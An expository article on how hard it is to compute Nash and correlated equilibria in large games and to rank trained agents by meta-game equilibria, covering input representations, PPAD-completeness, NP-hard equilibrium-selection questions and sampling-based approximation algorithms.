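# How hard it is to find equilibria and rank agents in large games, and where tractability claims mislead

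## Games, the size of their input and the kinds of hardness

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each decision-maker depends on what all of them choose. Its best-known concept is the equilibrium, a way of playing in which no player would gain by being the only one to change. Economists use equilibria to predict how people and firms will behave. Computer scientists have asked how long it takes to find one, and for many games with many players, no known method finishes in a reasonable time.

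People who evaluate AI systems often have a pool of trained programs that play against or alongside one another, and they rank the programs by solving a game whose payoffs are the results of that play. Researchers disagree about when this is feasible. The inventors of one ranking method, α-Rank, called it tractable, but a later group conjectured that it is NP-hard. To interpret either claim, one needs to know how the algorithm receives the game as input.

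### Players, profiles and equilibria

A normal-form game has N players, each with a list of strategies. If all the lists have the same length, k stands for that length. All players choose a strategy at once. Their choices together form a strategy profile, and the game assigns each player a number, the payoff, for every profile.

Tim Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses a game in which two cars meet at a crossing and each driver can stop or go. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

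| | Column driver stops | Column driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row driver goes** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has two obvious equilibria. In one, the row driver goes and the column driver stops. The row driver would lose 1 by stopping instead, and the column driver would lose 5 by going. In the other, the roles are reversed.

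Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one of them. If the other driver goes with probability q, going pays (1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q on average, and stopping pays 0. The two are equal at q = 1/6, so if both drivers go with probability 1/6, neither can gain by changing. This is a third Nash equilibrium, but a poor one, because both drivers expect a payoff of 0 and they crash one time in 36. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

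Let σ be a list of mixed strategies, one per player, and let u_i(σ) be player i's expected payoff. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if no player i can get more than u_i(σ) by switching strategies while everyone else keeps to σ. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, a player can gain at most ε by switching. For example, if both drivers go with probability 0.2, going pays −0.2 on average, so each driver expects 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04. Either driver could raise that to 0 by always stopping, so the pair of strategies is a 0.04-approximate equilibrium. Because ε depends on the payoff scale, theorists fix the scale first. Under Roughgarden's convention, no payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the 0.04 becomes 0.008.

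A traffic light does better than any of this. A fair coin picks between "row goes, column stops" and "row stops, column goes", and each driver sees only their own signal. A driver with a green light knows the other has a red one, and so gets 1 by going and 0 by stopping. A driver with a red light would get −5 by going, so neither driver gains by disobeying. Each driver's expected payoff is 1/2, and the cars never collide. Two drivers who flip separate coins cannot reproduce this, because they would sometimes both go.

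The light is an example of a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over profiles such that each player, told only the strategy drawn for them, does at least as well on average by following it as by switching. A looser version, the coarse correlated equilibrium, requires only that no player gains on average by committing to a fixed strategy before learning the one drawn for them. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. As Roughgarden points out, the larger sets are easier to compute with but less useful for predicting what players will do.

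### When the strategies are trained agents

Suppose a team has trained 50 poker programs and wants to compare them at tables with four seats. It can treat each seat as a player and each program as a strategy. A profile assigns one program to each seat, and the same program may occupy several seats. The payoffs are average winnings over many hands. Researchers call this a meta-game, meaning a game whose strategies are complete ways of playing another game and whose payoffs are measured rather than set by rules.

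"Agent" often means a player in writing on multi-agent systems (one of the four seats at the poker table), but in writing on evaluation it usually means a trained program (one of the 50 strategies). "The method scales to many agents" can therefore be a claim about either number. Four seats and 50 programs give 50⁴ = 6,250,000 profiles. A 51st program raises the total to 6,765,201, about 8% more, whereas a fifth seat with the original 50 programs raises it to 312,500,000, or 50 times as many.

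A game with N players and k strategies per player has k^N profiles. This number grows as a power of k when N is fixed, and exponentially in N when k is fixed. Two players with 100 strategies each have 10,000 profiles, and a team might be able to play all of them. Ten players with four strategies each have 1,048,576. Twenty players with eight each have about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer about 36,500 years to examine at a million profiles a second. Much practical evaluation, such as a tournament among chess engines, involves two players and many strategies, so the exponential growth in N does not apply.

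### Three ways a game can reach an algorithm

Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, meaning the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. For a game, that length depends on how the game is described. For example, 20 market stalls might stand in a ring, each charging one of eight prices and losing customers only to the stalls on either side. A stall's payoff then depends on its own price and those of its two neighbours.

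The most literal description of a game is a full table of every player's payoff in every profile. A game described this way is a listed game. The table holds N × k^N numbers, which for the stalls is 20 × 8²⁰, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹. At eight bytes per number, the table would take up about 184 million terabytes.

The ring can be described much more briefly. Each stall needs only a table covering its own price and its neighbours' prices, with 8³ = 512 entries, so 20 stalls need 10,240 numbers. A game with such a short description is called succinct. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) defines succinct games generally as those whose payoffs are all fixed by a string of length polynomial in the numbers of players and strategies, from which a polynomial-time procedure can compute any one payoff. A game can also be succinct without local interaction. If each stall's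 payoff depended instead on its own price and on how many of the others charged each price, by the same rule for every stall, 5,262,400 numbers would be enough.

Often nobody has a description of the game. An evaluator with a 20-player video game and eight trained programs, for example, has code that runs a match, and can learn the payoffs of a profile only by running matches. This is called simulator access, or black-box or query access in theoretical work. The written input is tiny, and the computing time goes into the runs. If matches involve chance, estimating the payoffs of even one profile takes many runs.

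| How the ring game arrives | What the algorithm has to work with | Size with 20 players | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Every payoff in every profile | About 2.3 × 10¹⁹ numbers | N × 8^N |
| Succinct | One local table per player | 10,240 numbers | 512 × N |
| Simulator access | N, k and a program to run | Two numbers, plus the runs | Depends on how many runs the method needs |

The stalls, prices and equilibria are the same in every row, but what counts as "fast" depends on the size of the input. An algorithm that looks once at each payoff in the full table runs in linear time when measured against the listed input, but in exponential time when measured against the succinct input. Both descriptions are correct, and with 20 players the algorithm needs 2.3 × 10¹⁹ steps in either case.

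This worry applies to a standard method that Roughgarden presents for finding a correlated equilibrium. The method uses one unknown for the probability of each profile, writes the equilibrium conditions as linear inequalities, and solves the system. It takes time polynomial in the number of profiles, so it counts as efficient for listed games, but for the stalls it means solving for 1.15 × 10¹⁸ unknowns. The 2015 paper *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* considers only succinct games because the full table would already be an exponentially large input, which makes the question of hardness moot.

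Under simulator access, the number of runs needed depends heavily on what one wants to find. Suppose 20 players with eight strategies each all get 0 in every profile except one secret profile, where everyone gets 1. Finding the secret profile takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ runs on average, because each failed run rules out only one profile. Finding a Nash equilibrium takes almost no work, since every profile is one except the 140 that differ from the secret profile in a single player's strategy. To confirm that a given profile is an equilibrium, an evaluator who can make no assumptions about the payoffs needs 141 runs, one for the profile itself and one for each player's seven alternatives. Counts like these don't depend on any unproved conjecture about computation, but they can fall sharply when the evaluator knows something about the game. Someone who knew that the stalls stood in a ring could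 recover every payoff with at most 10,240 runs, if the results were free of noise.

### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length n. Running times of n² and n³ qualify, but 2^n does not. Doubling the input length multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2^n. The class P contains the problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

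NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. Another problem in NP is satisfiability, which is the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. In 3SAT, its most common special case, the formula is a list of conditions that each mention at most three variables.

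A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any instance of A into an instance of B in polynomial time, and turns a solution of the B instance back into a solution of the original. A fast algorithm for B would then give a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. More generally, a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Because reductions can be chained, a new problem can be proved NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem, such as 3SAT, to it. Researchers have linked tens of thousands of problems in this way.

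A proof that a new problem is hard has to translate a known hard problem into the new one. It is easy to get this backwards and translate the new problem into the hard one, which doesn't prove hardness because easy problems can be translated that way too. For example, the search for the shortest road between two towns can be written as an integer program, which is an optimisation problem over whole numbers. Integer programming is NP-hard, but the shortest road is still easy to find, and navigation apps do it routinely.

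All of this depends on P ≠ NP, which remained unproved at the start of December 2026. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He wrote the day after AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture.

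### Why slow methods do not show NP-hardness

Showing that a problem is NP-hard requires a proof by reduction. It isn't enough that every known method takes exponential time, because that only describes what people have found so far. The distinction has turned out to matter in some cases.

Linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, is the classic example. By the mid-1970s researchers had constructed inputs on which the usual algorithm, the simplex method, takes exponentially many steps, and they had no alternative with a better guarantee. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that a different algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. More recently, until October 2026, every known algorithm for 3SAT took time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave one whose running time grows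 more slowly than that, though still not polynomially, and 3SAT is still NP-complete. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), from the same autumn, includes new algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games, which are both played over many moves. These algorithms run in quasipolynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential.

No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, yet the problem is probably not NP-hard. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is NP-hard only if NP = co-NP. Few researchers believe that equality, because it would mean that every formula with no satisfying values has a short, easily checked proof that it has none. Roughgarden gives the short argument for Megiddo and Papadimitriou's result.

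A reduction from satisfiability to finding a Nash equilibrium would turn each formula into a game, and would turn any equilibrium of that game back into either satisfying values for the formula or the answer "there are none". If a formula has no satisfying values, its game still has an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem, and a two-player game always has one with a short description. Anyone given that equilibrium could recompute the game from the formula, check the equilibrium, translate it back, and get the answer "there are none". The equilibrium would therefore serve as a short proof that the formula has no satisfying values, and every such formula would have a proof of this kind.

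The obstacle to proving that finding a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard is that an equilibrium always exists, whereas a logical formula may have no satisfying values. This obstacle disappears for questions that can have a negative answer, such as whether a game has a second Nash equilibrium, which is NP-complete to decide.

Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for problems whose solutions must exist because of an argument about paths in a directed graph. In the defining problem, arrows join 2^n points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Two small circuits compute the next and previous points for any given point. Given a point that starts a path, the task is to find another end of a path. One must exist, because the path has finitely many points to pass through and cannot run back into itself. Following the path will find its other end, but may take exponentially many steps.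 PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to this one, and finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for it, even in two-player games with every payoff listed.

PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. If P = NP, then PPAD-complete problems are easy too, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would make them hard, and the Megiddo–Papadimitriou argument suggests that nobody will. The evidence for their hardness is instead that sufficiently strong cryptographic assumptions imply it, and that any algorithm that can only query the path one point at a time needs exponentially many queries.

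PSPACE, at the other end of the scale, contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a program can test candidate solutions one after another and reuse the same memory for each. PSPACE-complete problems are therefore at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and probably harder. For example, in congestion games, where players share roads or network links that slow down with use, it is PSPACE-complete to find an equilibrium that players could reach from a given starting profile by a series of improving switches.

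### Worst cases and typical cases

These classes concern the worst case. An algorithm counts as polynomial only if its bound holds for every input of a given length, so a hardness proof needs only some family of difficult inputs. Researchers usually construct these inputs for the proof, for example as games whose payoffs encode a logical formula. The payoffs in a meta-game instead come from matches between programs trained to play well, and a hardness theorem does not settle whether payoff tables of that kind are difficult.

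Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could hold while existing solvers work well on the NP problems people care about, and that P = NP could hold with an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. The October algorithms for 3SAT come close to illustrating the second possibility. OpenAI also announced one, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used its parameters to calculate the input size at which it begins to improve on trying every assignment. Even the faster of its two versions is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size.

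The simplex method, by contrast, takes exponential time on contrived inputs but has worked well on real ones for decades. One can explain this by perturbing the numbers in a linear program slightly at random, which makes the method's expected running time polynomial. Roughgarden notes that, under standard assumptions, the hardness results for approximate equilibria rule out a similar result for two-player Nash equilibria, so no algorithm finds exact equilibria in polynomial time on all slightly perturbed games. This holds even though measured payoffs always contain some noise and the best-known algorithm for the problem, due to Lemke and Howson, closely resembles the simplex method. Particular families of games may still be easy, and finding out which ones takes either a proof about the family or tests on games drawn from it.

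## Nash equilibrium when every payoff is listed

A game with every payoff listed always has a Nash equilibrium, but Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument makes a proof that finding one is NP-hard very unlikely, so researchers needed other evidence that the problem is difficult. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that it is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players later that year.

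### The End-of-the-Line problem

The problem that defines PPAD, called End-of-the-Line, is to find another end of a path. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (Rubinstein, 2014) uses a version in which the points are strings of n bits and the two circuits are S, for "successor", and P, for "predecessor". An arrow runs from x to a different string y when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. The all-zero string starts a path because P maps it to itself and S does not. The task is to find either a string x with P(S(x)) ≠ x, which ends a path, or a string other than the all-zero one with S(P(x)) ≠ x, which starts one.

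With three bits, the arrows might run 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and 001 → 100, while 010 and 111 point to each other. The strings 110, 100 and 001 are then all correct answers.

Any end of a path is a valid solution. Requiring the end of the particular path that begins at the all-zero string makes the problem PSPACE-complete. Similarly, singling out one equilibrium of a game is NP-hard under several criteria.

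Proving that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete requires translating games into path problems and path problems into games. Nash's existence proof supplies most of the first translation. It uses a map that shifts each player's probabilities a little towards the strategies that would currently pay more. If the map leaves a list of mixed strategies unchanged, no player can gain by switching, so the list is an equilibrium. Such a list must exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid ball, or a region of similar shape, to itself leaves some point unchanged.

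The paths come from cutting the region, drawn here as a large triangle, into many tiny triangles. Each corner of a tiny triangle gets one of three colours, according to the direction in which the map moves it. A tiny triangle with all three colours lies close to a point that the map hardly moves. A walk can find such a triangle by entering from the boundary and moving from triangle to triangle, always crossing an edge with one red end and one blue end. No triangle has more than two red–blue edges, so the walk never branches. The triangles are the points of an End-of-the-Line problem, and the steps of the walk are its arrows.

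### How a game can imitate a path

Proving hardness requires the opposite translation, from an arbitrary path problem to a game. Daskalakis and his co-authors first run the paths through a cube as thin tubes, and define a continuous function on the cube that moves every point noticeably except near the ends of tubes. Anyone who finds a point that the function barely moves has found the end of a path. Computing the function takes only a modest number of additions, comparisons and similar operations.

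They then build a game whose equilibria carry out those operations. Suppose players x, y and z each choose 0 or 1, and each player's probability of choosing 1 represents a number. To make z's number the sum of the other two, they add a fourth player, w, who also chooses 0 or 1. If w chooses 0, it earns one unit for each of x and y that chooses 1. If w chooses 1, it earns one unit when z chooses 1. Player z earns one unit by choosing the opposite of w.

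Suppose x plays 1 with probability 0.2 and y plays 1 with probability 0.3. Then z plays 1 with probability exactly 0.5 in every equilibrium. If z played 1 with probability below 0.5, w would earn more from 0 and always choose it, so z would always play 1, a contradiction. If z played 1 with probability above 0.5, w would always play 1, so z would always play 0, again a contradiction.

Comparisons are harder because a player who earns x's number for playing 1 and y's number for playing 0 will choose the action with the larger number, but in a tie any choice is optimal. The proof handles this by computing the function at many nearby points and averaging the results, so that a few arbitrary answers have little effect.

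At this stage the game has many players with two strategies each, and each player's payoff depends on only a few others. A full table of payoffs would be exponentially long. The last step replaces these players with four larger ones, who act like lawyers representing them as clients. A lawyer's strategy names one client and one of that client's two options. The proof assigns clients so that no two clients of the same lawyer affect each other directly, and it adds a high-stakes side bet that makes each lawyer choose among clients with almost equal probability. If the original game had 3,000 players, each lawyer might have 750 clients and therefore 1,500 strategies. As the path problem grows, each lawyer gets more strategies, but there are still only four lawyers, so the table's length stays polynomial.

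Chen and Deng used only two lawyers. In the addition example, w responds to x, y and z, and z responds to w, so each influence is between a player that holds a number and a helper. One lawyer can therefore act for all the players that hold numbers and the other for all the helpers. This fails if a helper's payoff depends on the product of two numbers, because a lawyer acts for only one client at a time, so they used a construction that never multiplies two variables.

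*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that if PPAD ≠ P, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on infinitely many two-player games, even if it is allowed to return an approximate equilibrium whose error shrinks as a certain power of the game's size. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites cryptographic evidence that PPAD ≠ P, a 2022 proof by Bitansky and colleagues that PPAD is hard if two standard cryptographic problems are. These problems are learning with errors (solving linear equations that contain small random mistakes) and repeated squaring.

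### How precise the answer has to be

*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that, if PPAD ≠ P, no algorithm can find an equilibrium to within error ε in time polynomial in both the number of strategies and 1/ε. This hardness result applies when ε shrinks as the game grows, but leaves open the case where ε stays fixed, say at 0.05. Rubinstein attributes the gap partly to the averaging step, which seems to magnify errors by a factor that grows with the game.

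Chen, Deng and Teng also conjectured that adding random noise of a fixed size to every payoff would make two-player games easy. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem remains PPAD-complete under randomized reductions. Hard cases therefore remain whether the measurement noise is slight or large.

With three or more players, it may be impossible to write an exact equilibrium as a list of fractions. A two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. With three players, each player's expected payoff depends on products of the two opponents' probabilities, and the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational. Nash gave an example, a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has probabilities that involve √321. For three or more players, PPAD-completeness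 therefore applies to ε-approximate equilibria.

Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP to capture the problem of finding an exact equilibrium. It contains problems of finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum, with fractions as constants. Finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for games with three or more players. Restricting FIXP to piecewise linear functions, which never multiply two variables together or divide by a variable, gives the class PPAD.

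FIXP also matters to people who only need an answer close to an exact equilibrium, because a small ε does not guarantee closeness. Someone choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0.999 loses only 0.001 by always taking the second, yet the only equilibrium gives that choice probability 0. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that for three players, getting within any fixed distance below 1/2 of an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. At the time, this problem was not known to be in NP. An evaluator who ranks programs by their equilibrium probabilities needs this kind of closeness, and an ε-approximate equilibrium doesn't guarantee it.

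### Two-player zero-sum games

Much evaluation avoids all of these difficulties because it involves two players and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that program A beats program C by two points on average, B beats A by one, and C beats B by one. A player who picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c can find the largest average margin v that no opponent can push them below by solving:

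- maximise v, subject to
- b − 2c ≥ v (the opponent uses A)
- c − a ≥ v (the opponent uses B)
- 2a − b ≥ v (the opponent uses C)
- a + b + c = 1, with none of them negative.

The answer is a = 1/4, b = 1/2, c = 1/4 and v = 0. Every condition is linear in the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program. For a game with k programs it has k + 1 unknowns, and a computer can routinely solve it for thousands of programs. Each player can solve such a problem without knowing the other's plans, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the two solutions together form a Nash equilibrium.

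Khachiyan's algorithm for linear programming is only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that it performs more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the number of operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. For a zero-sum meta-game, the bound therefore depends on the number of programs and not on the precision of their recorded scores. Linear programming was already in P, so the new algorithm does not change which games are easy to solve. The change was larger for zero-sum games played over many moves. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games in which both players see everything, where the October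 algorithms had been quasipolynomial.

Linear programming does not extend to zero-sum games with three or more players, such as four-player poker. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has only one strategy and whose payoff brings the total to zero. The first two players face the same choices as before, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as general two-player games.

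In a two-player game that is not zero-sum, one player's expected payoff no longer determines the other's, and the equilibrium conditions involve both players' unknown probabilities at once. The conditions become linear again if the support of each mixed strategy is known, which is the set of pure strategies given positive probability. A simple exact algorithm solves a linear program for every pair of supports. With 100 strategies per player, there are about 1.6 × 10^60 pairs. The Lemke–Howson algorithm is usually much faster, but it also takes exponential time in the worst case.

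### Approximate equilibria by sampling

For a fixed ε, there is a method that takes much less than exponential time. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing large games using simple strategies*, considered two-player games with k strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. They proved that an ε-approximate equilibrium always exists in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of s strategies, with repeats allowed, as long as

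s ≥ 12 ln k / ε².

The proof starts from an exact equilibrium and draws s strategies at random from each player's mixed strategy. Each player then uses the frequencies in the sample in place of the original probabilities. For any one strategy, the chance that its payoff against the opponent's sample differs from its payoff against the original by more than ε/2 falls exponentially in sε². There are only 2k strategies to check, so a sample size proportional to ln k/ε² keeps all the differences small at once with positive probability, which means that at least one suitable pair of samples exists.

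The algorithm has no equilibrium to sample from, so it tries every possible pair of samples. Each player has at most k^s possible samples, so the running time is about k^(24 ln k/ε²) times the time needed to check one pair. This is quasipolynomial, and lower bounds that assume a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD suggest that no algorithm can do much better.

The bound is less encouraging for games of ordinary size. With 100 strategies per player and ε = 0.1, the formula requires 5,527 draws per player. Each player then has about 10^215 possible samples, giving about 10^430 pairs, far more than the 1.6 × 10^60 pairs of supports one could search to find an exact equilibrium. At this ε, the sample size is smaller than the number of strategies only when each player has more than about 11,200 strategies.

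Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. One picks any row strategy i, finds the column player's best response j to it, and then finds the row player's best response i′ to j. The column player uses j, and the row player uses i and i′ with probability 1/2 each. Each player makes the best choice at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching. In *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players*, Briest, Goldberg and Röglin (2008) extended the idea to any fixed number of players, but with p players the guaranteed error is 1 − 1/p, which is weak because any choice of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium.

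More elaborate methods have slowly improved the two-player guarantee. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) list guarantees of 0.3393 in 2008, 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.3095 in 2026 in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Under the 2026 guarantee, if payoffs are probabilities of winning, a player could still raise theirs by almost 31 percentage points by switching strategy. For three players the best guarantee is just over 1/2, and a general method for adding a player extends this to about 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five.

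Deng and colleagues also explain why nobody has found a single error guarantee that covers every number of players. They show how to turn an approximate equilibrium with a large error in a game with many players into one with a small error in a game with few players. An algorithm that achieved an error of, for example, 0.99 in polynomial time for every fixed number of players would therefore yield polynomial-time algorithms for every fixed error, however small.

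### Many players with few strategies

The hard games in these proofs have a small, fixed number of players and a growing number of strategies. A 20-player video game with eight trained programs to choose from has many players and few strategies, and for games like this the sampling method comes much closer to polynomial time.

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's own extension to N players needed samples that grew polynomially with N. Babichenko (2013), in *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games*, improved the bound, and Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2014), in *Simple Approximate Equilibria in Large Games*, reduced it to a constant times log k + log N, for fixed ε. Let M = N × k^N be the length of the payoff table. They proved that searching through all such samples takes about M^(log log M) time if k is at most a fixed power of N, and about M^(log log log M) if k is constant. (Their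 paper writes the first bound as N^(log log N), because it uses N for the length of the table.)

Counting the possible samples confirms both bounds and shows why their conditions are needed. A player has at most k^s samples of size s, so N players have at most k^(sN) combinations, which is less than M^s. When k is at most a power of N, s is proportional to log N, which is at most about log log M because the table is exponentially long in N, and this gives the first bound. For constant k the count is smaller, since a sample only records how often each of the k strategies appears, and there are at most (s + 1)^k possible sets of frequencies. With two players and many strategies, s is proportional to log k, which is about half of log M, and the running time is again roughly M^(log M).

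The notation hides a constant in the exponent, which depends on ε and can be large. Arieli and Babichenko (2017), in *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players*, give an explicit formula for a weaker goal, in which a fraction δ of the players may be able to gain more than ε. Samples of size

s = (32/ε²) × ln(8k/(εδ))

are then enough. The number of players does not appear in the formula, so for constant k, ε and δ the search takes polynomial time in M. With eight strategies and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 draws per player. Twenty players then have about 10^549 combinations of samples, which is roughly M^28. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but nobody could use it.

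A grid search also shows that equilibria with small errors are easier to find in listed games with few strategies per player. If every probability in an exact equilibrium is rounded to a multiple of 1/s, no player can gain more than 2Nk/s by switching strategies. Setting s = 2Nk/ε therefore keeps the error within ε, and there are at most (s + 1)^(kN) grid points to search. If k is constant, ε can be as small as 1/M and the search still takes only quasipolynomial time, M^(O(log M)). In two-player games, Chen, Deng and Teng proved PPAD-hardness for errors that shrink as a power of the game's size. A similar proof for listed games with few strategies per player would give every problem in PPAD a quasipolynomial algorithm, which few researchers expect.

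The difference comes from how many unknowns an equilibrium has compared with the length of the table. A game with two players and 512 strategies each has 262,144 profiles, as does a game with six players and eight strategies each. An equilibrium consists of 1,024 probabilities in the two-player game but only 48 in the six-player game. The two-player game has about 10^308 combinations of supports, and the six-player game has about 2.7 × 10^14.

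Proponents of an alternative to the Nash equilibrium can argue that theirs takes polynomial time to compute while Nash is intractable. This argument is strong for two-player games with many strategies, unless the game is zero-sum. If each player has 512 strategies, the payoff table holds 524,288 numbers. A method that takes time proportional to the table's length finishes almost at once, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for such games. The argument also applies to a poker table with four seats and 50 programs.

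The argument that rival methods are faster than computing a Nash equilibrium is much weaker for 20 players with eight strategies each. The table then lists M ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 payoffs, so any method that has to read all of it is infeasible, whether it computes a Nash equilibrium or something else. The time to find an approximate Nash equilibrium is only slightly more than polynomial in M. Arieli and Babichenko point out that even for their weaker goal, any algorithm has to look up a number of payoffs that grows as some fixed power of M, and so exponentially in the number of players.

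## Ranking by one chosen equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium does not by itself settle a ranking, because a game can have several equilibria that put the programs in different orders. Suppose two programs, A and B, play a cooperative card game with two seats, and each has its own signalling convention. Two copies of A score 2, two copies of B score 1, and a mixed pair scores 0. The game has three Nash equilibria:

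| Equilibrium | Score of A with an equilibrium partner | Score of B with an equilibrium partner | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both seats use A | 2 | 0 | A first |
| Both seats use B | 0 | 1 | B first |
| Each seat uses A with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Tie |

An evaluator who wants a single ranking needs a rule for choosing among the equilibria. A natural rule is to take the equilibrium with the highest total score, which here puts A first. In larger games this rule is NP-hard to apply, even with two players and every payoff listed.

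### Questions about equilibria that are NP-hard

Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, took six yes-or-no questions about the equilibria of a listed game and compared how hard each is to answer for Nash and for correlated equilibria.

| Question | Nash | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Does some equilibrium give every player at least r? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Is there only one equilibrium? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
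| Does some equilibrium use only strategies from a given list? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Does some equilibrium use every strategy on a given list? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Does some equilibrium use at least r strategies per player? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Does some equilibrium use at most r strategies per player? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

These questions can be NP-hard because, unlike the search for any one equilibrium, they can have the answer "no".

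Correlated equilibria are easier because the linear program that finds one can also include extra conditions, such as a minimum payoff for each player. An algorithm can test whether there is only one by maximising and minimising the probability of each profile and checking that the two values are equal for every profile.

The problem in the last row is NP-hard even for two-player zero-sum games, where finding an equilibrium takes only a linear program. An evaluator would face this problem if they wanted the equilibrium with the fewest programs, perhaps because it would be the easiest to explain.

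### A logical formula written as a game

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved most of these results for Nash equilibria, and several new ones, with a single reduction from satisfiability. They later changed the payoffs to get stronger conclusions in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*. Their example in the later paper starts from the formula

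(x or not y) and (not x or y),

which holds when x and y are both true or both false. The reduction turns it into a game in which two players have the same nine strategies. Four of them give a value to a variable, such as "x true". There is also one strategy for each variable, one for each of the two clauses, and a fallback strategy called f. The table gives a player's payoff for each of their own strategies (rows) against each of the opponent's (columns).

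| | x true | x false | y true | y false | Any variable or clause | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x true** | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **x false** | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **y true** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **y false** | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **Variable x** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Variable y** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Clause (x or not y)** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
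| **Clause (not x or y)** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **f** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ε |

Here ε is a small positive number. Suppose each player chooses "x true" with probability 1/2 and "y true" with probability 1/2. Each earns 1. Switching to "x false" or "y false" would earn −0.5, and every other strategy would earn 1, so this is an equilibrium. Choosing "x false" and "y false" with probability 1/2 each is also an equilibrium.

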